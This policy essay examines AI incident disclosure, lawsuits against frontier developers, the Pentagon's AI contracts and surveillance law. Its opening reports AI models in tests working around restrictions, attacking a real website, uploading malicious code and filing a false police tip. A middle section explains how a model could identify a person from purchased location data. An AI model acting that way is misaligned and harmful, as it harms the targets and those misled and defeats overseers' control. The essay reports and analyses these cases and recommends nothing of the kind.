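Anthropic's disclosures are a good test of self-reporting because they revealed a lot but came late. In September 2026 the company published an assessment of its summer incidents, based on a search of 481 million transcripts of its models' work. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that the models were connected to the real internet because someone had set up the test incorrectly, not because they had decided to escape. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access.

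Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four test runs. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malicious code to a public library that Python programmers use. An outside contractor had built all the tests, and Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected.

A second report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), followed on 9 October. In it, Anthropic described unintended actions by Claude on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the effects minimal.

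In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably misled nobody. But Anthropic took two months to detect it and tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The police had a point. A more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person, and for two months they would not have known that a machine had written it. But without Anthropic's disclosure, they might never have found out. No AI law seems to have required the company to tell anyone. SB 53 did not, because the tip injured nobody, so the episode shows a gap in the law's coverage rather than its enforcement.

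A legal deadline might not have helped much either. California's reporting period starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that does not check its models' records can stay within the deadline indefinitely. For incidents like this one, requiring developers to monitor their models would matter more than requiring them to report what they find.

Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that looks for signs of a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When the monitor detects an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This should shorten the delay next time, but Anthropic did it by choice, and outsiders mostly have to take the company's word that the monitor works.

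### Lawsuits under older laws

American officials have so far acted against frontier developers mainly under laws that predate modern AI. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under its consumer protection law and for negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026). It accused the company of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT was. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others.

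After Florida's September request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. This is a much bigger change than anything the new AI laws have visibly achieved. But the company did not say the lawsuit caused the pause, and it was also dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach. The judge had not ruled on Florida's request by mid-November.

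On 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), they want the court to ban these companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on that date. They also want to stop AI systems from running research on how to build more capable AI.

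The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, a general ban on unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful, including building AI that improves itself and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

Standing is a serious obstacle, but a lower one than it was for the lawyers and journalists in *Amnesty*. The Supreme Court found the surveillance they feared too uncertain to count as an injury, and a federal court would probably reach the same conclusion about a future catastrophe. But California state courts do not have to apply that rule.

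Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs have had to show since 2004 that they lost money or property because of the practice they are suing over. In 2023, in the California Medical Association's case against the insurer Aetna, the state's supreme court held that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission. Time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count. So a nonprofit that already worked on AI safety might be able to sue under this law based on the kind of spending that didn't give the *Amnesty* plaintiffs standing.

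The nonprofits also have evidence of a kind that people suing over secret surveillance lacked, and some of it comes from the companies' own disclosures. Their complaint cites the false police tip on its first page of allegations. Relying on company disclosures makes the lawsuit easier to bring but gives companies a reason to disclose less next time, at least where no law requires them to report.

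Even if the plaintiffs have standing, they may not get the order they want. Hetzscholdt finds their evidence of safety problems persuasive but thinks the case for such a broad ban is much weaker. He points out that not fully understanding a system is different from being unable to control it. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were also cautious about suing to prevent a future disaster.

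No AI statute in California forbids a company to build a more capable model, so the plaintiffs are using a general law to fill what they see as a gap. None of the companies had filed a response by 13 November. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division also face a separate lawsuit, which accuses them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

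## What happens when limits on government use of AI rest on surveillance law?

A contract that bans only illegal surveillance permits everything the law allows, including buying Americans' location records without a warrant. In early 2026, Anthropic wanted to forbid mass surveillance of Americans even where it was legal, while the Pentagon wanted to use AI models for anything lawful. The government blacklisted Anthropic when it refused the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's wording and pointed to surveillance law as a safeguard. After criticism, it added a ban on tracking Americans with purchased data, the only surveillance term it has published that seems to go further than the law.

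### The ultimatum to Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

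In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to drop them. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defense work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

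Anthropic's chief executive turned him down two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. He also explained that a promise to obey the law was not enough, because the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, which AI can combine into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life".

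On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. The next morning, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei emailed him to say they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The law at issue in her case concerned the risk that an adversary would sabotage a military system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and argued only that it could not trust the company. Lin added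 that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the label under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to Huamani (2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*), the majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorized. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that it would probably grant the request.

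Both cases concern how the government may treat a supplier. Neither is likely to settle what it may do with Americans' data.

### Buying data without a warrant

Many phone apps record where their users go, and data brokers collect these records and sell them to customers that include the military. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, described the military's purchases in a brief supporting Anthropic, *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). X-Mode, a data broker, paid developers to put its code in their apps, including a Muslim prayer app, and sold the resulting location data to military customers. The NSA and other Pentagon agencies have bought internet traffic records that can reveal which websites a person visits.

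The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in 2021 that it bought phone-location data and kept the U.S. portion in a separate database. Staff needed only the agency's own approval to search it. The agency reported approving searches five times in two and a half years, which suggests restraint, but outsiders could not verify this.

The main statutes do not stop these purchases. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what the government can demand from communications companies but does not cover data brokers. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act does not explicitly regulate purchases either, and the Pentagon maintains that they fall outside it. This coverage gap is large because brokers sell much of what an agency would otherwise need a court order to get.

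The Fourth Amendment is the remaining protection. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant to get a week of a suspect's location records from his phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency considers that ruling "narrow" and thinks it does not cover purchases. This view has some basis, because a broker sells willingly and other customers can buy the same data. But the Court was worried about how much such records reveal, and they reveal just as much when an agency buys them. No independent court had ruled on the purchases by March 2026, according to Laperruque's *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (2026). If the agencies are wrong about *Carpenter*, the purchases are also an example of an interpretation gap.

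### Collection abroad under Executive Order 12333

Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan signed in 1981, sets the general rules for American intelligence agencies and is the basis for much of their collection abroad. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* explains that the order, unlike Section 702, lets agencies collect in bulk without choosing a target or answering to a court. In one program, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days.

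This data includes Americans' communications because Americans call people abroad and internet companies route and store messages around the world. The FBI has specific rules for searching Section 702 data for information about Americans, but none for searching this data. It needs only a "valid purpose" and must otherwise obey the law. Just Security considers it almost certain that the order brings in far more information than Section 702, but the government publishes no regular figures that would confirm this.

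A president can also change the order without Congress, and perhaps without telling the public. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse revealed that Justice Department lawyers thought a president could depart from an executive order without issuing a new one. On that view, a president who departs from the order has waived it rather than broken it.

### How a language model builds a profile

Suppose a Pentagon office buys a month of phone-location records for Columbus, Ohio. The records identify each phone by a code and give no names. One phone spends most nights at the same house and most weekdays at a dental practice. County property records name the owners of the house, and the practice's website lists its dentists. One woman appears in both, so the office can infer that the phone is probably hers.

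The same phone was at a mosque on three Fridays, at a cancer clinic twice, and outside an army base on the afternoon of a protest. Purchased browsing records from the house show visits to a lawyer's website. The dentist's public posts criticize a war. The agencies interpret the law as requiring no warrant for any of these steps.

An analyst could do all this by hand, but it might take two hours per phone. For 10,000 phones, that would be 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. A language model can read the location records, web pages and posts together, suggest a name and write a summary, and many copies can work at once. The amount of work involved used to protect most people from this kind of attention, and no statute replaces that protection when models can do the work quickly.

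The profile may also be wrong. If the dentist's husband works at the same practice, the model could attribute his movements to her and still write a confident summary. Just Security points out that predictions about people are especially hard to check. If a model flags someone as a threat and no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something prevented the attack.

Language models also weaken the rules on data agencies already hold. An intelligence report might mask a dentist's name but mention her profession, her city and the boat she wanted to buy. A model with access to other records could work out who she is without anyone filing a request to unmask her. Using a model can also bypass the rules on US-person queries. If an analyst asks it who is organizing a protest, it can name an American the analyst never searched for.

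That loophole resembles the FBI's participants filter. The Justice Department eventually counted each use of that filter as a query. Agencies could likewise count a model's answers as queries and log every American the model names, but the rules would have to require this. Just Security notes that Congress has not addressed the use of AI under Section 702, and that any surveillance court rulings on it remain classified.

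### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump banned Anthropic. It published the main clauses the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The first clause lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the permission Anthropic had refused to give. Most of the others limit this permission only by referring to existing law and policy.

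The Pentagon promises to follow four named legal authorities and its own directives when it handles private information for intelligence work. A separate clause bars it from using the models for domestic law enforcement, except as the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws permit. The government already had to obey these rules, so the promises mainly give OpenAI grounds to end the contract. Their value to the public depends on what each authority forbids.

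| Authority | What does it restrict? | Who might detect a breach? | Can the executive branch change it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Unreasonable searches, but not purchases of data, in the agencies' view | Judges, if a case reaches them | No, though its lawyers can interpret it in secret |
| National Security Act of 1947 | Little about handling data; it mainly organizes the agencies and requires them to inform Congress | Congress's intelligence committees | No |
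| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Wiretaps and similar collection, but not purchases, in the Pentagon's view | The surveillance court and Justice Department lawyers | No |
| Executive Order 12333 | Collection of Americans' information, in general terms | Mostly the agencies' own lawyers and inspectors general | Yes |
| Pentagon directives | Collection and use of Americans' information by Pentagon staff | Mostly the Pentagon's own reviewers | Yes |
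| Posse Comitatus Act | Use of the military as police, unless another law allows it | Judges, usually in a criminal case | No |

The Pentagon's own rules show how little such a reference can add. Its 2016 intelligence manual lets staff deliberately collect "publicly available" information about Americans if they reasonably believe a department function requires it. The manual counts information as publicly available if anyone can buy it, as the ACLU and CDT point out, so a broker's file on the dentist qualifies.

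Another clause forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". The Pentagon could argue that monitoring is constrained if a supervisor has to approve it. The words "private information" also left the Pentagon free to use personal data from brokers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), which cites Axios.

### The March amendment

Critics noticed these gaps within days. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). On 2 March OpenAI announced two more sentences for the deal. The first provides that, "consistent with applicable laws", nobody may intentionally use OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The second records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate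 tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including by buying or using commercial personal data.

The second sentence is a real improvement. Existing law does not clearly forbid the Pentagon from tracking Americans with purchased data, so the sentence would have little point if it only restated the law. A Pentagon official who asked OpenAI's model to track the dentist using a broker's records would almost certainly break the contract.

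The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" make the limits less clear for larger projects. When a bulk purchase includes Americans' data, agencies usually say they picked it up while looking for foreigners. Laperruque gives the example of a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users whose location data the military bought. If only 1 percent of the users were American, the purchase would include nearly a million Americans, and the Pentagon could still deny that it had deliberately tracked any of them.

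"Surveillance" is also ambiguous. Laperruque notes that the government has long used the word only for collecting data, so searching the data afterwards does not count. The amendment helps by covering the "use" of purchased data, but the Pentagon might argue that sorting people by the websites they visit is analysis, not tracking or monitoring. Judging by its public statements, OpenAI would disagree, but the published clauses do not settle the question.

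OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had agreed not to let its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, use the models without a new agreement. This restriction may matter more than the definitions, because those agencies hold much of the most sensitive data. Laperruque calls it meaningful but asks whether an intelligence agency could have another Pentagon office run requests on its behalf.

### Would anyone notice a breach?

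OpenAI has a better chance of noticing violations than Anthropic had. It runs its models on cloud servers with its own safety software, including classifiers that look for forbidden uses. Some of its engineers and safety researchers also have security clearances and work with the government. OpenAI claims these measures let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its limits.

That seems too strong. A classifier could flag a request to list everyone who attended a protest. But if an official uploads a table of phone codes and coordinates, the software may not be able to tell whether the phones' owners are American, where the data came from or what the official will do with the answer. An engineer with a clearance might know more but could not legally tell the public about a classified project.

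If OpenAI found a breach, it could terminate the contract, though it says it does not expect to need to. Termination would stop the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models but would not erase a profile they had already produced. The dentist would probably never learn of the profile, and she is not a party to the contract. If she sued the government, she would face the same standing problem as the plaintiffs in *Amnesty*, who could not prove that the NSA had collected their messages.

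OpenAI also says the Pentagon cannot weaken the limits by changing the rules, because the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today". The published clauses only partly support this. They give an exact date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but they identify the surveillance statutes only by the year Congress passed them, give no date for Executive Order 12333, and refer to "applicable" directives, which could mean whichever ones apply at the time. Other parts of the contract may settle the question, but even if they tie the limits to today's surveillance law, the limits would still have that law's gaps.

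### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon says that it obeys the law and that a supplier should not add its own rules. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans and called such surveillance illegal. Amodei thinks some of it is legal, but he and Parnell probably mean different things by "mass surveillance." According to Just Security, the government does not count surveillance under Section 702 or Executive Order 12333 as mass domestic surveillance, because neither is aimed at Americans.

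The Pentagon has a stronger argument about who should decide. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Voters cannot replace the head of Anthropic as they can a president, and an army has good reason to avoid a product that might refuse an order. According to the official who negotiated with Amodei, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this kind of control creates.

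This argument doesn't easily explain why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms. OpenAI runs the safety software and can update it, so it has more practical control over what the Pentagon does than Anthropic had. The Pentagon may have agreed because OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes." But Lin found that the government was retaliating against Anthropic, which suggests that the dispute was only partly about the terms.

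Anthropic's flat ban had the advantage of not depending on what government lawyers secretly consider lawful. But the ban was narrower than it sounded. Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, and the ACLU and CDT, which sided with Anthropic, cite reporting that the company had not objected to Claude being used on data collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. If so, Claude could have been used to search the emails of Americans who had written to foreign targets. And since Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude, it would have had to trust the Pentagon to keep to the ban.

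Many critics think neither company should be writing these rules. According to TechRadar, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies. A contract also binds only one supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised the same concerns, so a company that insists on strict terms may lose the work to one that does not.

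Just Security recommends that Congress require agencies to disclose how their models perform and how they affect Americans, and to show that the rules on keeping, masking and searching data still work when a model reads the data. Congress could also close the data-broker gap directly. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it.

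### National security exclusions in AI laws

AI laws do little to fill these gaps. California's SB 53 does not count harm from the federal government's lawful activity as a catastrophic risk, so it too depends on what other laws permit. The EU's AI Act goes further and excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a government agency or a private contractor runs them. EU lawmakers included this exclusion because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

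Suppose a European intelligence service used a language model to build the same kind of profile of a dentist in Lyon. If it used the system only for national security, the Act's rules on testing, record-keeping and human oversight would not apply, and neither would its outright bans, such as the one on social scoring. If the police used the same system to investigate burglaries, the Act would apply. Whether the Act applies therefore depends on what counts as national security, and the government using the system will usually be the first to decide that.

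The exclusion refers to AI systems, not to the general-purpose models they are built on, so a company that sells its model commercially in Europe must still test and document it, even if a spy agency is also a customer. But the AI Office would learn little from the tests and documents about how the agency uses the model.

European agencies still have to respect human rights law. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had authorized it. Campaigners brought the case in 2013, after the Snowden leaks, and waited almost eight years for the final judgment.

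## Which remedies changed behaviour after 2013, and do AI rules contain them?

The clearest changes after 2013 came from a judge who delayed an approval, companies that encrypted data they had left exposed, and a contractor who gave secret documents to reporters. Outside advocates and published opinions gave judges and Congress better information, which sometimes led to better rules. Congress has had to bargain over Section 702 every few years because of its sunset clause, but collection continued when the law lapsed in June 2026. AI laws require some publication and give insiders some protection, but none requires a frontier developer to get an approval that it could later lose.

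### Outside advocates and published opinions

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 ended the bulk collection of phone records and changed how the surveillance court worked. It required the court to name at least five outsiders who could receive classified information. The court had to appoint one of them in any case that raised a new or significant question of law, unless the judges found this inappropriate.

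In 2015 one of the first advocates, Amy Jeffress, argued against letting the FBI search Section 702 data for evidence of ordinary crimes. Judge Thomas Hogan disagreed, but he ordered the government to report each time such a search led agents to read information about an American. The advocates' 2018 proposal for written reasons took longer to have an effect. The FBI started asking agents for their reasons only after the government appealed and lost in July 2019 on a narrower point about record-keeping.

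This is good evidence that an advocate can change a rule, but weaker evidence that one can change conduct, because agents kept running improper searches until the FBI changed its software in 2021. The advocates also depend on the court to appoint them and cannot appeal on their own. In *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (2026), Goitein, who directs the Brennan Center's national security program, told senators that the court still hears only from the government in too many cases, and that the 2024 law limited the issues advocates may address and tilted their selection toward former government staff.

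The 2015 act also required the Director of National Intelligence to review every opinion with a significant interpretation of the law and publish as much of it as practicable. The government had already begun releasing opinions in 2013, under pressure from the leaks and from lawsuits, so the act was only partly responsible for their publication. But it made publication mandatory, and Congress learned about the FBI's improper searches from the published opinions before it tightened the rules in 2024.

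The duty carries no penalty, so the March 2026 opinion could stay secret past its deadline. On 10 June Senator Wyden introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *To amend the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 to improve transparency* (2026), that would require the opinion's release within 14 days. The bill would also require the government to publish opinions that an outside advocate nominates, but it too contains no penalty.

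AI laws have nothing like the advocate. When a developer tells California that an event was not a reportable incident, or tells the European Commission that its model poses no systemic risk, nobody has the job of arguing the opposite. The EU's panel of scientists can start an inquiry by warning the AI Office about a model, which is useful but different from answering the company's arguments during the inquiry.

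AI companies have to disclose more about their own safety rules than the NSA did before 2013, but SB 53 does not require California's attorney general to publish the office's interpretations of those rules or the reasons for them. If the office privately concluded that OpenAI had interpreted its safety framework correctly when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, other companies might learn of that conclusion through their lawyers, while the public went on assuming that the framework meant what it appeared to mean.

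### A judge who would not approve

Upstream collection of messages that merely mentioned a target, known inside the government as "abouts" collection, continued after Judge John Bates criticised it in 2011. The new rules he obtained banned NSA analysts from searching upstream data for Americans, because so many of its messages came from people with no connection to a target. On 24 October 2016 the government told the court that analysts had been running these searches far more often than it had previously disclosed.

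The yearly certifications were then up for renewal. Judge Rosemary Collyer blamed the late disclosure on an institutional lack of candor and twice put off her decision, the second time until late April 2017. The NSA could not find a fix it was confident would satisfy her. On 30 March it submitted new procedures that ended "abouts" collection, and she approved them on 26 April. The agency also said it would delete most of the upstream data it had already gathered.

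The NSA had defended this kind of collection for years and gave it up only when it needed Collyer's approval. She did not order the agency to stop, but given the timing, her delay in granting approval is the most likely cause.

This remedy worked because the agency needed a decision. Collyer did not have to prove a violation beyond what the government had admitted, calculate a fine or defend one on appeal. Meta was in the opposite position in Ireland, where it kept its money and went on transferring data for as long as the case lasted.

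The judge had less control than this suggests. The old certifications remained in force while she waited, so "abouts" collection went on for months after the disclosure. She also learned of the problem from the government. The change did not reduce upstream collection either. Goitein cites about 85.3 million upstream internet transactions a year as of 2021. That is more than three times the rate in the months Bates examined, even though the agency had stopped collecting the messages that troubled the court most.

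No AI law described so far requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before training or releasing a general-purpose model. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but only after it is on sale. The EU's delayed rules for high-risk uses do require an assessment before sale, but for most of those uses the developer does the assessment itself.

If California had to approve each large developer's safety framework every year, it could have told OpenAI to fix the wording that OpenAI admitted was ambiguous in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI would have had a reason to do so quickly. Under SB 53, the attorney general instead has to bring a case and win it.

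Yearly approval could delay useful models if the office were slow, and an office that lacked expertise might approve everything it received. The surveillance court renewed the phone-records program 41 times, so the power to refuse is a weak check if the judge hears only one side and accepts the government's premises.

### The law that lapsed while collection continued

A sunset clause is supposed to put the burden on those who want to keep a power, and this has worked with some success. The approaching expiry of Section 215 gave Congress a reason to act on the phone records in 2015. The 2018 renewal of Section 702 added querying procedures for the FBI, and the 2024 renewal added audits and approval rules. But supporters of surveillance can use a deadline too, and the 2024 renewal also widened the range of companies the government could compel to help.

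In April 2026 Congress missed its own deadline for a long renewal and passed two short extensions. The House approved the second by 261 to 111 on 30 April, according to The Washington Times (2026). The House had also passed a three-year renewal, which the Senate declined to take up. Wyden let the second extension go through after the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee agreed to secure the release of the March opinion within 15 days, as Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reported. The leaders could ask the administration to publish the opinion but could not compel it to, and by the time it refused, Wyden had already given up his leverage.

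He tried again in June with a bill that would have extended Section 702 by another five weeks, until 17 July, and ordered the release of the opinion. Congress did not pass it, and the whole part of the statute that contained Section 702 expired on 12 June.

Very little changed the next day, because Congress had written a transition rule in 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) quotes its main provision, under which any order, authorization or directive already issued "shall continue in effect until the date of the expiration". The surveillance court had approved a year of collection on 17 March 2026, so the directives sent to companies under that approval are valid until March 2027, and the court can still supervise them.

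So the webmail company that hosts the hypothetical arms broker's account still has to hand over his messages, and it keeps its immunity from lawsuits if it does. If it refuses, the surveillance court can fine it. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) puts the fines at $250,000 a day or more, so within four days a company that kept refusing would owe at least as much as SB 53's maximum penalty for a violation.

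The company would also have a poor argument. In 2008 Yahoo was resisting a directive when the temporary law behind it expired. The surveillance court ruled that the directive remained in force, and Congress later strengthened the transition rule, according to the Brennan Center. The center wants a warrant requirement and had an interest in showing that a lapse was harmless, but the Congressional Research Service describes the rule the same way.

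The rule sensibly prevents a dispute in Congress from stopping surveillance overnight, which would harm the country. But it also makes the sunset a considerably weaker threat, because a government that gets its certifications approved shortly before the deadline can continue surveillance for most of a year after the statute lapses.

The threat becomes serious in March 2027, after which the government would generally have to rely on traditional individual court orders, which covered about 600 targets in 2025. It would presumably have to drop most of its roughly 350,000 Section 702 targets or find another legal basis. On 6 June two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies look for alternatives and, if necessary, draft an executive order. If the president signed one, the end of Section 702 could leave Americans with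 fewer safeguards than the statute gave them. Goitein warned in January that the government could avoid new limits in one law by relying on looser laws or by buying data.

#### The fight over the defense bill

Supporters of renewing Section 702 want to settle the matter before the new Congress takes office in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Republican Senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach Section 702 to the yearly defense authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, has openly explained the hurry. Democrats won both chambers in November, and he expects "a very different 702" if the new Congress writes it.

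In November, the Director of National Intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director wrote to Congress that delay would put American lives at risk (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). On 12 November, an alliance of 27 groups asked congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of the defense bill. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) argues that supporters of a warrant requirement will have more leverage next year.

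Wyden told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he feels closer to real reform than ever before. This is partly because of a personnel dispute. Democratic support for renewal collapsed after President Trump picked Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to temporarily lead the intelligence director's office. Sledge describes the collapse as temporary. On 18 November, negotiators had still not settled whether the defense bill would include Section 702, and a rival Senate bill would add a warrant requirement.

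A sunset clause would have the opposite effect if it were copied into an AI safety law. Section 702 gave powers to the agencies being supervised, so they stood to lose those powers when it expired. SB 53 imposes duties on the companies it covers, so an expiry date would reward any company that blocked renewal. The closer equivalent would be an expiry date on a permission, such as an agency's authority to use a model on Americans' data. The Pentagon's contracts for "all lawful purposes" rest mostly on powers that have no expiry date. Goitein notes that Section 702 is one of the few surveillance authorities that have one.

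### Encryption and transparency reports

In October 2013 the Washington Post reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA and its British counterpart were copying data from the private links between Google's data centers abroad, and between Yahoo's. The NSA collected this data under Executive Order 12333. By spring 2014 both companies were encrypting those links. In 2016 WhatsApp gave more than a billion users end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and recipient have the keys.

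No American law required any of this. Companies wanted to reassure foreign customers, and engineers at Google were furious about the tapping. James Clapper said in 2016 that the leaks had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by about seven years. He meant this as a complaint, and his agencies had an interest in stressing the damage, but his estimate is consistent with when the companies acted.

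How much this protects someone from PRISM depends on who holds the encryption keys. If the broker uses ordinary webmail, the company encrypts his messages in transit but can read them on its servers, so it can hand them over. An end-to-end encrypted service can hand over his messages only as scrambled text. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* describes a grand jury subpoena that the messaging service Signal received in October 2026 in an ordinary criminal case. Signal could supply only the dates the account was created and last connected.

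Other services keep much more data, including records of who contacted whom, and a backup stored under the company's own key can undo the protection encryption gives. Users who lose a password may also lose all their data. Encryption has not made Section 702 obsolete, since the program had 89,138 targets in 2013 and almost four times as many in 2025. The government may be getting less readable text from each target, but it publishes nothing that would show this.

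Companies needed the government's permission to include surveillance court orders in their transparency reports, which count the government's demands for data. Google had published such reports since 2010, but secrecy rules kept those orders out. Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Facebook went to court after the leaks, and in January 2014 the Justice Department let them publish the numbers in broad ranges, such as 0 to 999. Congress put a version of this into the USA FREEDOM Act. The ranges can show that demands are growing, but not whether any of them were lawful.

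AI companies have made similar technical changes. After its models acted on real websites, Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations, so a model being tested there cannot send the police a false tip. SB 53 and the EU's code of practice make companies describe their safety measures but largely let them choose which measures to take.

Encryption was also an easier choice for a company than restricting a model. It kept an outsider away from customers' data, and customers liked it, whereas restricting a model usually makes the company's own product slower or less capable. Encryption is also easier for the public to check. Signal publishes its code for anyone to examine, while people outside Anthropic have to trust that it disconnected its tests.

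### People who speak out

Nearly all the public changes after 2013 began with an insider's disclosures. Without Snowden, the ACLU would probably have lacked standing to challenge the collection of phone records, and Google might have taken years longer to encrypt its links. Internal channels had not produced these changes, although how hard Snowden tried them is disputed. He said he had raised concerns with several officials. The NSA found one email, in which he asked a question about legal training material.

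Snowden had little legal protection if he complained internally and none if he went to the press. A 1998 law set out how intelligence employees and contractors could take an urgent complaint to Congress but did not forbid their employers from punishing them for it. President Obama forbade retaliation against employees in 2012, in a directive that did not clearly cover contractors. Congress extended protection to contractors only in January 2018, in the same act that renewed Section 702.

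In June 2013 prosecutors charged Snowden with theft and with two offenses under the Espionage Act, each carrying up to ten years in prison. American courts have not let defendants under that act argue that a disclosure served the public. Snowden reached Russia, which made him a citizen in 2022. His critics have a serious point. He took far more documents than the debate about Americans' privacy required, many of them about foreign military matters, but the law treated those documents and the phone-records order alike.

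Employees of AI companies are much safer than Snowden was. Most of what they know is protected as a trade secret rather than classified, so someone who talks to a reporter usually risks being sued and losing their career rather than going to prison. SB 53 adds protection for safety staff who report to officials, and European law also covers contractors and some public disclosures. But companies can still use money to keep people quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned if they did not sign an agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the terms within days without a regulator having to act.

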